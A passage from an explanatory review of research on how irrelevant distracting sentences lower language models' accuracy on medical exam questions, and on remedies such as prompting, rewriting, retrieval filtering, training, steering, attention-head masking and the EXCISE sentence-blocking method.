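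Memorisation of exact questions probably explains only part of the scores models get when the question is hidden. A model that could identify a MedQA question from its three wrong options should have chosen "None of the provided options" when that replaced the correct answer. GPT-5-mini chose it only 3.5% of the time with the question hidden, but 72.4% of the time with the question shown, so it didn't avoid that option in general.

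The hidden-question test is therefore a warning about exam scores in general, and it says little about distracting sentences.

### Whether models can tell what is irrelevant

Vishwanath and colleagues write that their MedDistractQA findings suggest language models "natively lack the logical mechanisms" needed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant clinical information. Their evidence is that accuracy fell when they added irrelevant sentences to the questions. But accuracy would also fall if a model recognised that the sentences were irrelevant and still let them affect its answer.

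The paper also contrasts the models with human clinicians, who it says can filter out such details. No doctors were given the same questions, so the study doesn't measure the size of that difference. The paper also suggests that stronger models lost less accuracy because they can recognise illogical information, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that language models in general lack this ability.

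The way researchers built the tests also gives some reason for doubt. GPT-4o wrote irrelevant sentences for MedDistractQA, then treated at least two of them as evidence. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote sentences for MEDQA-TD, and some of them changed its answers. Writing an irrelevant sentence on request is easier than spotting one in a vignette, but a model that can write one must have some grasp of the difference between relevant and irrelevant details.

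Hong and colleagues found more direct evidence in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. They used these to measure how well each sentence fitted the rest of its case. When the distracting sentence had turned a right answer into a wrong one, it was the worst-fitting sentence 78 to 93% of the time. A typical vignette has about eight sentences, so chance would give roughly 13%. The models had therefore represented the sentence as out of place on most of the questions where it misled them.

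This contradicts the strongest reading of the claim by Vishwanath and colleagues, that the models have no way to tell the distracting sentence apart. It doesn't show that the models understand relevance as a doctor would. The measurement compares how similar the representations are, so a joke about a novel may stand out simply because its topic differs from the rest of the case. A relevant detail can also be unusual, such as a recent trip abroad in a patient with a fever. The signal also doesn't appear in every model. In the larger MedGemma (27 billion parameters), the distracting sentence was the worst fit in only 2 to 17% of the MEDQA-TD questions.

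Vishwanath and colleagues also suggest that models give too much weight to whatever comes late in the text, regardless of its medical importance. The MEDQA-TD results partly support this, since sentences at the end of the vignettes did more harm than those placed earlier. But lateness doesn't fully explain the results, because for models that answered without reasoning, sentences at the start were not consistently less harmful than those in the middle.

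The evidence better supports a narrower version of the original claim. Many of these models contain information that could help them ignore the distracting sentence, but that information doesn't reliably control the answer.

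## Instructions, rewriting, retrieval and training as remedies

If a model already carries some information about which sentence is irrelevant, telling it to use that information might be enough. Hong and colleagues tried four versions of this idea on Qwen3-8B with thinking off, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Meerkat. They told the model to ignore irrelevant text, had it write out a chain of thought, had it judge every sentence before answering (a method called I³C), or had it rewrite the question without its irrelevant parts (System 2 Attention).

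In each cell of the table, the first number is the change in accuracy on MEDQA-TD and the second is the change on clean questions, both in points. The I³C row shows the change from adding I³C to a chain of thought. The other rows compare each remedy with plain letter scores.

| Remedy | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meerkat | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore | −0.5 / +0.6 | −0.2 / +0.2 | −0.2 / +0.3 | 0.04 |
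| Chain of thought | +10.5 / +6.8 | +7.1 / +6.0 | +10.7 / +9.7 | 2.0 to 6.1 |
| I³C | −4.7 / −4.6 | −0.7 / −0.7 | −5.5 / −8.0 | 10.1 to 20.3 |
| System 2 Attention | +2.8 / +0.2 | +15.0 / −0.6 | +8.1 / +0.9 | 3.2 to 4.2 |

The second number matters because a remedy that raises both scores equally makes the model better at exams without making it harder to distract.

### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text

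The instruction was a single sentence placed just before the question: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant conditions in the problem description." It did not improve any of the three models' scores on MEDQA-TD, and on MedDistractQA the changes ranged from −1.1 to +0.5 points. Vishwanath and colleagues also tried an explicit instruction on the nonliteral questions of MedDistractQA and found no significant effect (p = 0.341).

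Even with the instruction, the model has to decide which sentence is irrelevant and keep it from affecting the answer. In one reply, Llama called a remark a red herring and then followed it, which suggests that a model can recognize an irrelevant sentence and still be influenced by it. The test by Hong and colleagues also made it hard for an instruction to work, because letter scores gave the models no chance to write out which sentences were relevant.

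More elaborate prompts don't seem to help reliably either. *Lost in the Noise* tested a prompting method meant to help models find relevant material in a long input, on three open models with three kinds of irrelevant text. In seven of the nine combinations, the average score changed by about two points or less. The other two results came from the same small model, whose score fell 6.3 points with random chat history and rose 8.1 with hard negatives (passages that only look relevant).

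Examples may work better than instructions. Shi and colleagues put solved mathematics problems into the prompt, some with an irrelevant sentence that the solution didn't use. The models then handled irrelevant sentences in new problems better, with every prompting technique the team combined with the examples. Unlike a general instruction, such an example shows the model what irrelevant text looks like. However, these were older OpenAI models working on school mathematics, and neither Vishwanath and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report trying this with medical questions.

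### Letting the model reason first

A chain of thought raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MEDQA-TD from 33.7% to 44.2%. Its accuracy on clean questions also rose, so the drop from clean questions to MEDQA-TD narrowed only from 29.7 to 26.0 points. The drop narrowed by about one point in the other two models, from 21.1 to 20.0 in Llama and from 25.3 to 24.3 in Meerkat.

The benefit looks larger as a share of the answers each model initially got right. Qwen3-8B lost a net 47% of these answers without a chain of thought and 37% with one. Llama's loss fell from 34% to 30%, and Meerkat's from 40% to 33%. Reasoning therefore gives some protection, but it mostly improves general accuracy. That is still a good reason to use it if the user can wait two to six seconds for an answer, which in these tests was 50 to 160 times as long as without reasoning.

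*Lost in the Noise* concludes that extra reasoning makes models perform worse when the input is noisy. The more closely the irrelevant text resembled the question, the more the models wrote before answering and the less accurate they became. Longer irrelevant text did not make them write more, so the extra reasoning seems to come from the resemblance, perhaps because the models check whether the text is useful.

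The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because text that resembles the question could both lengthen the reasoning and cause errors, without the longer reasoning causing the errors. Cutting the reasoning short might then make no difference, or do harm. Qwen3-8B lost much less accuracy on MEDQA-TD in its thinking mode, which suggests that long reasoning can help with medical questions of this kind.

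Another way to use more computing time is to check the model's reasoning as it writes. Yang and colleagues had a model develop several partial solutions to a mathematics problem at once while a second model scored the steps, so that only the most promising solutions continued. This raised the accuracy of the steps by up to 6.29% on problems unlike those in the training data. A medical version would need a second model that can detect bad diagnostic steps, and the same joke might mislead that model too.

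### Judging each sentence before answering

I³C, which Wu, Shen and Jiang proposed in 2024, has the model judge whether each sentence in the vignette is relevant to solving the problem and give a one-sentence reason. A typical MEDQA-TD vignette needs about eight of these judgements. A program then pastes them all above the question, with an instruction to consider them and ignore the irrelevant conditions, and the model writes its chain of thought.

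This made all three models slower and less accurate. Qwen3-8B lost nearly five points on both the clean questions and MEDQA-TD, while Llama lost 0.7 points on both. On MedDistractQA, the losses ranged from 2.8 to 6.9 points. Meerkat's results are weak evidence about the method because only 37% of its judgements followed the requested format, compared with 99% of Llama's.

The loss on clean questions suggests that the procedure interferes with answering in general. A model might mark an important finding as irrelevant and then disregard it. The judgements may also do harm by repeating the distracting sentence's words. In the question about the aunt's parrot, judging its teardrop-shaped feathers irrelevant would repeat the word "teardrop", and language models tend to favour words that have already appeared. Hong and colleagues did not test either explanation.

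Even a correct judgement leaves the distracting sentence in the question, where the model can still use it.

### Rewriting the question

System 2 Attention, which Weston and Sukhbaatar introduced in 2023, removes the irrelevant sentence instead of labelling it. The model is first given the vignette and the question, without the answer options, and extracts the parts that would help someone answer accurately. It then answers from this extract, with the options restored and the original text left out.

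The results depended on whether the rewrite left out the distracting sentence. Hong and colleagues counted a sentence as kept if the rewrite retained at least 80% of its content words. The table shows how often sentences were kept in four models, with nonliteral sentences first and bystander sentences second.

| Model | Rewrites that kept the sentence (%) | MEDQA-TD before (%) | MEDQA-TD after (%) | Change on clean questions |
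|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 8 / 12 | 50.7 | 66.8 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 / 37 | 40.7 | 55.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 86 / 91 | 33.7 | 36.5 | +0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 99 / 100 | 19.9 | 21.0 | not tested |

Phi-4 left about nine in ten of the distracting sentences out of its rewrites and recovered about four fifths of the accuracy it had lost. Qwen3-8B copied most of them into its rewrites, and its accuracy improved little. When a rewrite kept the distracting sentence, the method raised accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

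Exam performance doesn't fully explain this ability, since Qwen3-8B scores slightly higher than Llama on clean questions. Qwen3-8B may just be less likely to delete anything. Hong and colleagues had each model answer from its own rewrite, so their study doesn't show how much Qwen3-8B would gain from a rewrite by Phi-4. Judging by these figures, a better rewriter would probably help it a great deal.

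Llama kept bystander sentences more than twice as often as nonliteral ones, and it gained 11.0 points with bystander sentences and 19.1 with nonliteral ones. It may have kept more bystander sentences because a relative's illness can be part of a patient's history. When a model is asked to extract useful information, keeping an aunt's remark about low blood sugar is more reasonable than keeping a joke about a novel.

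On clean questions, the method lowered scores by no more than 0.6 points for any model with results. But exam vignettes are short, and nearly every sentence in them serves a purpose. A long patient record contains far more irrelevant text to remove and more chances to delete something important, so the loss could be larger in practice.

*Lost in the Noise* gives some reason for this concern. It tested three methods that automatically reorganise or refine what a model reads, on tasks with much longer irrelevant text, and found little improvement. The methods often removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task required. They also relied on language models for the sorting, and the noise misled those models as well.

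### Whose idea of relevance to use

Any method that removes text needs a standard for what is relevant. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees, who were medical students or more senior, to provide one. The trainees answered questions from four medical datasets, then labelled each sentence of the patient's case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. At least three trainees worked on each question, and the majority decided each sentence's label.

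The final set has 1,300 questions, averaging 21 sentences each. The cases are difficult, and fewer than half of the trainees' answers were correct.

Hao and colleagues compared the trainees' labels with the sentences that four language models treated as important. For the three open models, they used ContextCite, which estimates how much each sentence contributed to an answer by leaving out random sentences and measuring the effect. They selected as many top-scoring sentences as the trainees had marked relevant. GPT-4o labelled the sentences itself, following the trainees' instructions. Agreement with the trainees was 65.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 56.2% for Qwen-14B, 47.7% for GPT-4o and 44.9% for Qwen-72B.

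These percentages don't allow a fair ranking of the models, because GPT-4o's come from its own account of what was relevant, while the others come from ContextCite's measurements of what the models used. What a model lists as relevant can differ from what it uses, as the red herring reply shows. Hao and colleagues also noticed that models often focused on superficial cues, such as an extreme laboratory value that was irrelevant to the question.

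They then removed the low-relevance and irrelevant sentences and tested GPT-4o on what remained. The first row of the table gives its accuracy with the full text, and the other rows give the change in points.

| Who chose the sentences to remove | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 95.6% | 68.5% | 74.5% | 16.4% |
| Trainees | +0.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +24.8 |
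| GPT-4o | +1.8 | +10.4 | +8.6 | +8.8 |
| Qwen-72B | −1.8 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +22.4 |

Shortening the cases according to the trainees' choices improved the models' accuracy on all four datasets. According to the abstract of *MedPAIR*, the trainees' accuracy also improved when they worked from the shortened cases. The removed sentences were mostly ordinary clinical details, such as normal test results, old medications and travel history, so even text that belongs in a medical record can apparently reduce a model's accuracy.

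However, the trainees' labels may give away part of the answer. The trainees answered each question before labelling its sentences, and Hao and colleagues discarded the labels of anyone who answered wrongly. The remaining labels came from people who had already chosen the correct option and would probably mark the evidence for it as relevant. Keeping only those sentences also removes details that make other diagnoses plausible, which a doctor facing an unsolved case could not do. GPT-4o's own choice of sentences helped about as much on three of the datasets, so this hint may not fully explain the improvement.

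Agreement with the trainees poorly predicted which choices would help. Llama agreed with them most, but its choices improved GPT-4o's accuracy the least. On MedXpertQA, which has ten options per question, the three sets of choices that added more than 22 points all kept as many sentences as the trainees had marked relevant. GPT-4o set its own number and gained much less. The amount of text removed may therefore matter more on that dataset than which sentences are removed.

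Removing sentences also made some right answers wrong. Hao and colleagues gave models only the highly relevant sentences and calculated the share of previously right answers that became wrong. This share was 2.1 to 6.5% for GPT-4o, depending on the dataset, and 8.8 to 18.5% for Qwen-14B. They call it the spurious rate because they reason that a model that answers correctly only when given an irrelevant sentence is using a false cue.

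That reading is possible, but under the trainees' instructions, a sentence of low relevance could still help rule out alternatives. A model might answer incorrectly without such a sentence because it has lost useful evidence. The rate therefore reflects both this loss and reliance on false cues.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that people can't label every sentence in real time in a clinic. Their results are more useful for indicating what a good automatic filter might achieve. GPT-4o's own choices of what to remove suggest that a capable model can do much of this filtering.

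### Retrieval as a source of distraction

Retrieval-augmented generation adds text instead of removing it. A program searches a medical library for passages related to the question and gives them to the model, which should then depend less on its memory. If weak knowledge makes a model easier to distract, the added passages might help.

Vishwanath and colleagues tested retrieval on clean MedQA questions, using *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. A program called MedCPT converted each question and each paragraph of the book into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The program then compared the directions of the two vectors by their cosine similarity:

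cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the paragraph's vector, q · p is their dot product, and ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The paragraph with the highest result went into the prompt.

Most models did worse with the textbook paragraph than without it, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. The losses were smaller than those on MedDistractQA, but they occurred even though nobody had written these paragraphs to mislead. In a further test on six models, replacing the most similar paragraph with a lower-ranked one made no significant difference.

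Models that lost more accuracy with retrieval also tended to lose more on MedDistractQA, but the relationship was weak. Losses with retrieval accounted for 17% of the variation in losses with nonliteral sentences (r² = 0.17) and 18% of that with bystander sentences. Vishwanath and colleagues take this as a sign that retrieved text confuses models in a similar way to the distracting sentences. But differences in general ability alone could produce a correlation of this size, if weaker models handle any additional text badly.

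Similarity search can easily find a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't help answer the question. A vignette mentions the patient's age, symptoms, medical history and test results, and its vector reflects all of them. For the boy with red urine, a paragraph on urinary infections in children might score highly without mentioning adenovirus or its genetic material. A distracting sentence could make the search worse, since a joke about single-stranded DNA might cause it to return passages about other viruses. Vishwanath and colleagues did not test retrieval with distracting sentences.

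*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured how often retrieved passages are useful. Eighteen medical experts examined the 16 top-ranked passages for each of 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the USMLE. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported something a correct answer had to contain. Only 22% of the passages were relevant overall, and 15% for the USMLE-style questions.

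The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 82% of the USMLE-style questions. This may explain much of the result with Harrison's textbook, because Vishwanath and colleagues used the same search program and gave the models only one paragraph. Kim and colleagues searched a much larger library, including research articles, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, so the rate for a single textbook could be different.

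The models were also poor at choosing among the passages they received. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was more vulnerable to irrelevant passages than GPT-4o. Experts judged 93.8% of Llama's statements correct when it cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one, while GPT-4o's rate fell from 97.1% to 95.2%.

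Kim and colleagues then tried two improvements. They trained a small model on the experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages, and they used the answering model's first response as a new search query. These were Llama's results on MedQA when the search returned 16 passages:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 67.2 |
| Standard retrieval | 66.0 |
| With filtering | 72.0 |
| With the new query | 73.4 |
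| With both | 76.2 |

Retrieval can therefore help a small model considerably if the passages are good. The combination also raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12.0 points on MedMCQA, another collection of medical exam questions, and by up to 8.2 on MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on those two sets but nothing on MedQA, where it already scored 92.2% without retrieval. Standard retrieval lowered that score no matter how many passages GPT-4o received.

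None of these questions contained an added distracting sentence, so the gains don't show that better retrieval protects against one. The filter removes irrelevant passages that the search brings in, but it doesn't remove a joke from the vignette. The new query could make matters worse if the joke has misled the model's first response, because the program will then search for material about the wrong diagnosis and may find a lot of it.

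### Training on distracting examples

Training could teach a model to ignore irrelevant text without adding any steps when it answers. Ordinary medical training and distilled reasoning haven't reliably done this, but neither is designed specifically to reduce distraction. *Lost in the Noise* provides the most detailed evidence on training that is, though it doesn't study medicine.

The researchers built a training set in which each question came with irrelevant text, a helpful hint, both or neither. They trained three open models on it using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer. The other also rewarded reasoning that quoted or paraphrased the hint, which a separate model checked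 against the original hint.

The table shows average scores for two of the models on the paper's tasks with hard negatives. The averages are harmonic means, which give low scores more weight.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| Rewards for the answer and its source | 33.4 | 44.4 |

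Supervised fine-tuning made both models much worse. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning helped, and rewarding the use of the right source helped further. Rewarding only the answer also rewards a model that followed the noise and was right by luck, or that already remembered the answer. The larger model gained less than three points even from the best method, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

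The gains carried over to some new material. The random documents and chat histories in the test came from different collections than those in the training set, and the researchers removed training examples that closely resembled the test. But both sets contained the same three kinds of irrelevant text, and the same procedure generated their hard negatives. The results therefore don't show that the models would ignore a kind of irrelevant text absent from training.

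Yang and colleagues also found that training on math problems with difficult irrelevant material made models more robust, including on problems unlike the training examples. The best results came from combining such problems with continued pretraining, which extends a model's original training. This consistently did better than LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains only a small set of added parameters. However, all the irrelevant material came from one automatic generator, so it was probably more uniform than the remarks people make to doctors.

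No published study appears to have trained a model on medical questions with distracting sentences and then tested it on a different kind of distracting sentence. A simple study of this kind would train a model only on nonliteral sentences and test it on bystander sentences. Hao and colleagues plan to fine-tune models on the trainees' relevance labels, which could also be used to reward a model for using the right parts of a case.

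A medical training set would also need some irrelevant sentences that suggest the correct option. If every irrelevant sentence suggested a wrong option, as in MedDistractQA and MEDQA-TD, a model could raise its score by rejecting whichever option the sentence suggested. It would then get a question wrong whenever the sentence happened to suggest the right diagnosis.

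## Blocking the distracting sentence inside the model

Researchers can also interfere with a model's calculations while it processes a question, without rewriting the text or retraining the model.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each token has a hidden state at every layer, and components called attention heads update it with information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. The model picks its answer letter using the hidden state of the prompt's last token. A joke in the vignette can therefore affect the answer only if attention heads carry information about it to later tokens.

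### Steering

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to push it towards a behaviour. Hong and colleagues made their vector from 190 questions that were not in the test set. They recorded the hidden state at the point where the model answers, with and without a distracting sentence, and averaged the differences. They added this average at one layer while the model answered new questions, which should move a distracted model's hidden state back towards what it would be without the distracting sentence.

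Steering raised accuracy on MEDQA-TD by 4.7 points in Qwen3-8B with thinking off, 1.9 in Meerkat and 1.1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The distracting sentences had lowered these models' accuracy by 21 to 30 points, so steering recovered little of the loss. On questions without distracting sentences, steering raised accuracy by about half a point.

Steering may have done so little because the vector is the same for every question, while different distracting sentences can push the model towards different options. Averaging a push towards A with a push towards C largely cancels both.

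A better vector might still work. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the hidden states used to build the vector. This greatly affected how well steering worked across three models and four families of tasks. The best vectors came from hidden states when the model was about to produce the target behaviour. Hong and colleagues took theirs from just before the answer letter, which seems to fit, so the source of their vector isn't an obvious mistake.

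The strength of steering can also vary with the input. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the formula

h′ = h + (c · [h 1]) d

Here h is the original hidden state, d is the steering vector and c is a second, learned vector that determines how much of d to add. A method like this could steer more strongly when a model is distracted than when it isn't, although at any given layer it would still move the hidden state along the same line. Hong and colleagues did not test such a method.

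In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), steering made a model's moral judgments depend less on contextual changes to a scenario, with a modest loss of other abilities. The weak results on MEDQA-TD are therefore evidence against using one fixed vector for this task, not against steering in general.

### Switching off attention heads

Niu and colleagues found that models favour words already in the prompt, and traced much of this effect to a small share of the attention heads. For questions about capital cities, they identified 36 such heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Mentioning another capital in the prompt raised its average rank among the model's possible next words from about 1,757th to 38th. When they switched off the 36 heads, the mentioned capital ranked only about 1,290th.

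The heads differed from topic to topic, though. The method selected 30 for questions about national languages and 110 for questions about companies' products. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) therefore looked for heads that matter across topics. They switched off the 2 to 4% of heads that at least half of their 16 topic-specific searches had selected. This roughly halved the models' tendency to favour a sentence from the prompt, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points when the prompt contained no added sentence.

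Hong and colleagues adapted this search to medical questions. They trained each model's mask, the list of heads to switch off, on questions where a distracting sentence had changed a right answer to the target option. Training favoured masks that lowered the target's score relative to the correct option, changed clean answers little and switched off few heads. The final masks switched off 83 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 250 in Phi-4.

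The table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meerkat and Phi-4. The last row gives accuracy when Hong and colleagues blocked the added sentence without changing the heads.

| | Clean question | Sentence suggests a wrong option | Sentence suggests the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 64.9 | 40.8 | 78.5 |
| Selected heads off | 57.7 | 58.8 | 32.9 |
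| Added sentence blocked | – | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The masks raised accuracy with misleading sentences by 18 points, but they apparently made the models avoid whichever option the sentence suggested. If the masks had only removed the sentence's influence, the three scores in the middle row would be about equal. But accuracy with helpful sentences was 25 points below the masked models' clean score. With helpful bystander sentences, Llama picked the correct option only 19.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

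General damage from losing heads doesn't explain this. When Hong and colleagues instead switched off random heads, with the same number in each layer, Llama's clean accuracy fell further, to 40.4%, but it still scored 55 to 60% with helpful sentences.

The training questions are a more likely cause. In all of them, the sentence suggested a wrong option, so a mask that suppressed the suggested option always did well. A mask trained on both misleading and helpful sentences might behave better, but Hong and colleagues did not train one. Liu and Chu's earlier work could not have revealed the problem because the sentence they put in the prompt never gave the correct answer.

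### Blocking a known sentence

Blocking acts on the distracting sentence instead of the attention heads. It sets the attention from later tokens to the sentence's tokens to zero, and the model otherwise runs as usual. As the table shows, this brought accuracy close to the clean level whether the sentence suggested a wrong option or the correct one.

Blocking the distracting sentence inside the model has almost the same effect as deleting it. When Hong and colleagues compared the two in Llama, accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on both clean and altered questions. The hard part is therefore knowing which sentence to remove, since nobody labels the irrelevant ones in a real case.

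In MEDQA-TD, the distracting sentence comes last in 97% of the vignettes. Blocking the last sentence of every vignette raised accuracy by 18.6 to 30.9 points, depending on the model and sentence type. When Hong and colleagues moved the distracting sentence to the start or middle, doing this lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 9.1 points, presumably because it now blocked real clinical findings.

### How EXCISE chooses a sentence

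EXCISE, a method from Hong and colleagues, blocks a sentence only if that sentence influences the answer more than any other in the vignette and fits poorly with the rest of the case. An important symptom may have a lot of influence, but it should stay unblocked because it should fit the case. The method also leaves an odd remark in place if it doesn't affect the answer.

EXCISE begins by reading the model's scores for the answer letters. The margin m is the score of the leading option, o1, minus the score of the runner-up, o2. The program then blocks each sentence in turn, reads the scores again and calculates the sentence's influence:

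a_i = m − (l_o1 − l_o2)

Here l_o1 and l_o2 are the scores of the same two options when sentence i is blocked. A large positive a_i means that the leading option loses much of its lead without that sentence, and a negative a_i means that its lead grows. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, which isn't available to EXCISE.

For the second condition, the model reads each sentence by itself, then reads the rest of the vignette without it. EXCISE takes a hidden state from each reading and calculates their cosine similarity, c_i. It converts this into a score for how badly the sentence fits, which Hong and colleagues call discordance:

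d_i = −(c_i − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within a vignette. A sentence with a discordance of 1 is one standard deviation less similar to the rest of its vignette than the average sentence is.

The raw hidden states are almost useless for this comparison because, in most of the models, they all point in nearly the same direction. In the three models used for the main results, a single direction accounts for 94 to 98% of the variation between sentences. EXCISE subtracts the average hidden state and removes this direction before it calculates the similarities. When Hong and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen3-8B with the distracting sentence in the middle of the vignette, removing the direction increased the share of questions in which that sentence was the worst fit from 5–6% to 70–92%.

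EXCISE then takes the sentence with the largest a_i and checks its d_i. If d_i exceeds a threshold, the model answers again with that sentence blocked. Otherwise, EXCISE keeps the original answer. Hong and colleagues used a separate set of questions to choose the threshold, which was 1 for Qwen3-8B and Llama and 0.5 for Meerkat.

### The parrot example

Some invented numbers show how EXCISE would handle the question about the aunt's parrot, in which Llama chose teardrop cells instead of smudge cells.

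Suppose Llama scores teardrop cells 2.0 above smudge cells, so m is 2.0. Blocking the parrot sentence drops teardrop cells to 1.5 below smudge cells, so the sentence's influence is 2.0 − (−1.5) = 3.5. Blocking a sentence about the patient's blood count might instead widen teardrop cells' lead to 2.6, so its influence would be −0.6. If no other sentence scores above 3.5, EXCISE picks the parrot sentence.

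Suppose the average similarity in this vignette is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the parrot sentence has a similarity of 0.10. Its discordance is −(0.10 − 0.30) / 0.10 = 2.0, which is above Llama's threshold of 1, so EXCISE blocks the sentence. The smudge cells then have the most influence on the answer.

Llama labelled the remark about the parrot a red herring in its chain of thought, but followed it anyway. EXCISE uses the letter scores to select a sentence before the reasoning begins and keeps it blocked while the model writes, so it doesn't rely on the model to act on its own judgement.

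### Results in three small models

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after EXCISE. The changes are in percentage points and were calculated from unrounded scores. For the two tests with added sentences, the scores are averages over nonliteral and bystander sentences.

| Model | Clean MedQA | MEDQA-TD | MedDistractQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 63.4 → 61.7 (−1.6) | 33.7 → 56.4 (+22.8) | 50.3 → 61.0 (+10.7) |
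| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.7 → 59.6 (−2.1) | 40.7 → 57.4 (+16.7) | 54.5 → 59.5 (+5.0) |
| Meerkat | 63.0 → 61.5 (−1.5) | 37.7 → 59.2 (+21.4) | 53.9 → 61.4 (+7.5) |

EXCISE recovered about 77 to 85% of the accuracy the models had lost on MEDQA-TD. The gains on MedDistractQA were smaller, mainly because the models had lost less accuracy on it. These gains are a useful check because Vishwanath and colleagues built that test independently.

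The method also helps models that write out their reasoning. Adding it to a chain of thought raised accuracy on MEDQA-TD by a further 13.5 to 17.3 points. The three models then scored 61 to 64%, which is 6 to 9 points below their scores on clean questions with a chain of thought alone.

EXCISE doesn't seem to steer models away from the right answer, which was the main fault of the head masks. When the added sentence suggested the correct option, the three models and Phi-4 scored 1 to 3 points above their clean accuracy with EXCISE, so it removed most of the undeserved help. Across these four models, EXCISE narrowed the gap in accuracy between helpful and misleading sentences from 38.5 points to 6.7.

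For Phi-4 and Llama, having the model rewrite the question before answering works about as well as EXCISE. On MEDQA-TD, Phi-4 scored an average of 66.8% with rewriting and 66.0% with EXCISE. Rewriting did not reduce its accuracy on clean questions, while EXCISE lowered it by 1.9 points. Llama did slightly better with EXCISE than with rewriting on MEDQA-TD and slightly worse on MedDistractQA. EXCISE has a clear advantage in models such as Qwen3-8B, which tend to copy the distracting sentence into the rewrite. It is also four to five times as fast as rewriting, at 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per question.

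### The cost on clean questions

A loss of about two points on clean questions could outweigh the gains on distracting ones, because most real questions may contain no distracting sentence. For Llama, EXCISE lowers accuracy by 2.1 points on clean questions and raises it by 5.0 points on MedDistractQA questions. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of questions contained a sentence like those in MedDistractQA. This threshold is about 17% for Meerkat and 13% for Qwen3-8B. With the more harmful sentences in MEDQA-TD, the threshold falls to between 6 and 11%.

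More answers also changed than the small net loss suggests. EXCISE blocked part of the vignette in 19 to 30% of clean questions, which contain only sentences from the original case. In Llama, this turned 6.4% of the right answers wrong and 4.7% of the wrong answers right. Hao and colleagues found that losing part of a case isn't always harmful, but EXCISE evidently sometimes blocks a sentence that the model needs.

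A more accurate model has more right answers to lose. If the answers of a model with 95% accuracy changed at the same rates as Llama's, it would lose nearly six points on clean questions. Llama's loss did grow to 4.0 points on the professional medicine section of MMLU, where its accuracy starts at 76.1%. Qwen3-8B starts higher there, at 82.7%, and gained 0.4 points, so the pattern may not hold for other models. That section has only 272 questions, so 0.4 points is a single answer.

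### What each condition contributes

Hong and colleagues tested EXCISE with only one of its two conditions. Each cell shows percent accuracy on clean questions, then on MEDQA-TD.

| Sentence that EXCISE blocks | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meerkat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential, if it fits poorly | 61.7 / 56.4 | 59.6 / 57.4 | 61.5 / 59.2 |
| Most influential | 53.2 / 47.2 | 52.2 / 48.3 | 55.1 / 49.6 |
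| Worst fit, if above the threshold | 61.7 / 56.0 | 60.0 / 57.8 | 61.7 / 57.6 |

Blocking the most influential sentence regardless of fit lowered accuracy on questions without a distracting sentence by 8 to 10 points compared with no intervention. In those questions, the most influential sentence is often a key clinical finding.

Using fit alone worked about as well as the full method. The distracting sentence was usually the worst fit in these tests, so the program didn't need to measure its influence. But the fit-only version also blocked a sentence in 92 to 94% of clean questions, usually without affecting the answer. A record of what it blocked would therefore be little help in judging whether the model had been misled.

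The full method is more informative because it blocked a sentence in 79 to 94% of the questions where the distracting sentence had drawn the model to the target option, but in only 7 to 21% of those the model answered correctly both with and without that sentence. A block could therefore serve as a warning that an answer needs checking, although blocks on clean questions would produce many false alarms.

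Simpler measures of influence did worse. Hong and colleagues tried choosing the sentence that received the most attention at the point where the model answers, while keeping the condition about fit. With nonliteral sentences, Qwen3-8B scored 37.6% this way, compared with 36.4% without intervention and 58.7% using EXCISE. The attention a sentence receives is evidently a poor guide to its effect on the answer, at least in that model.

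### Several irrelevant remarks

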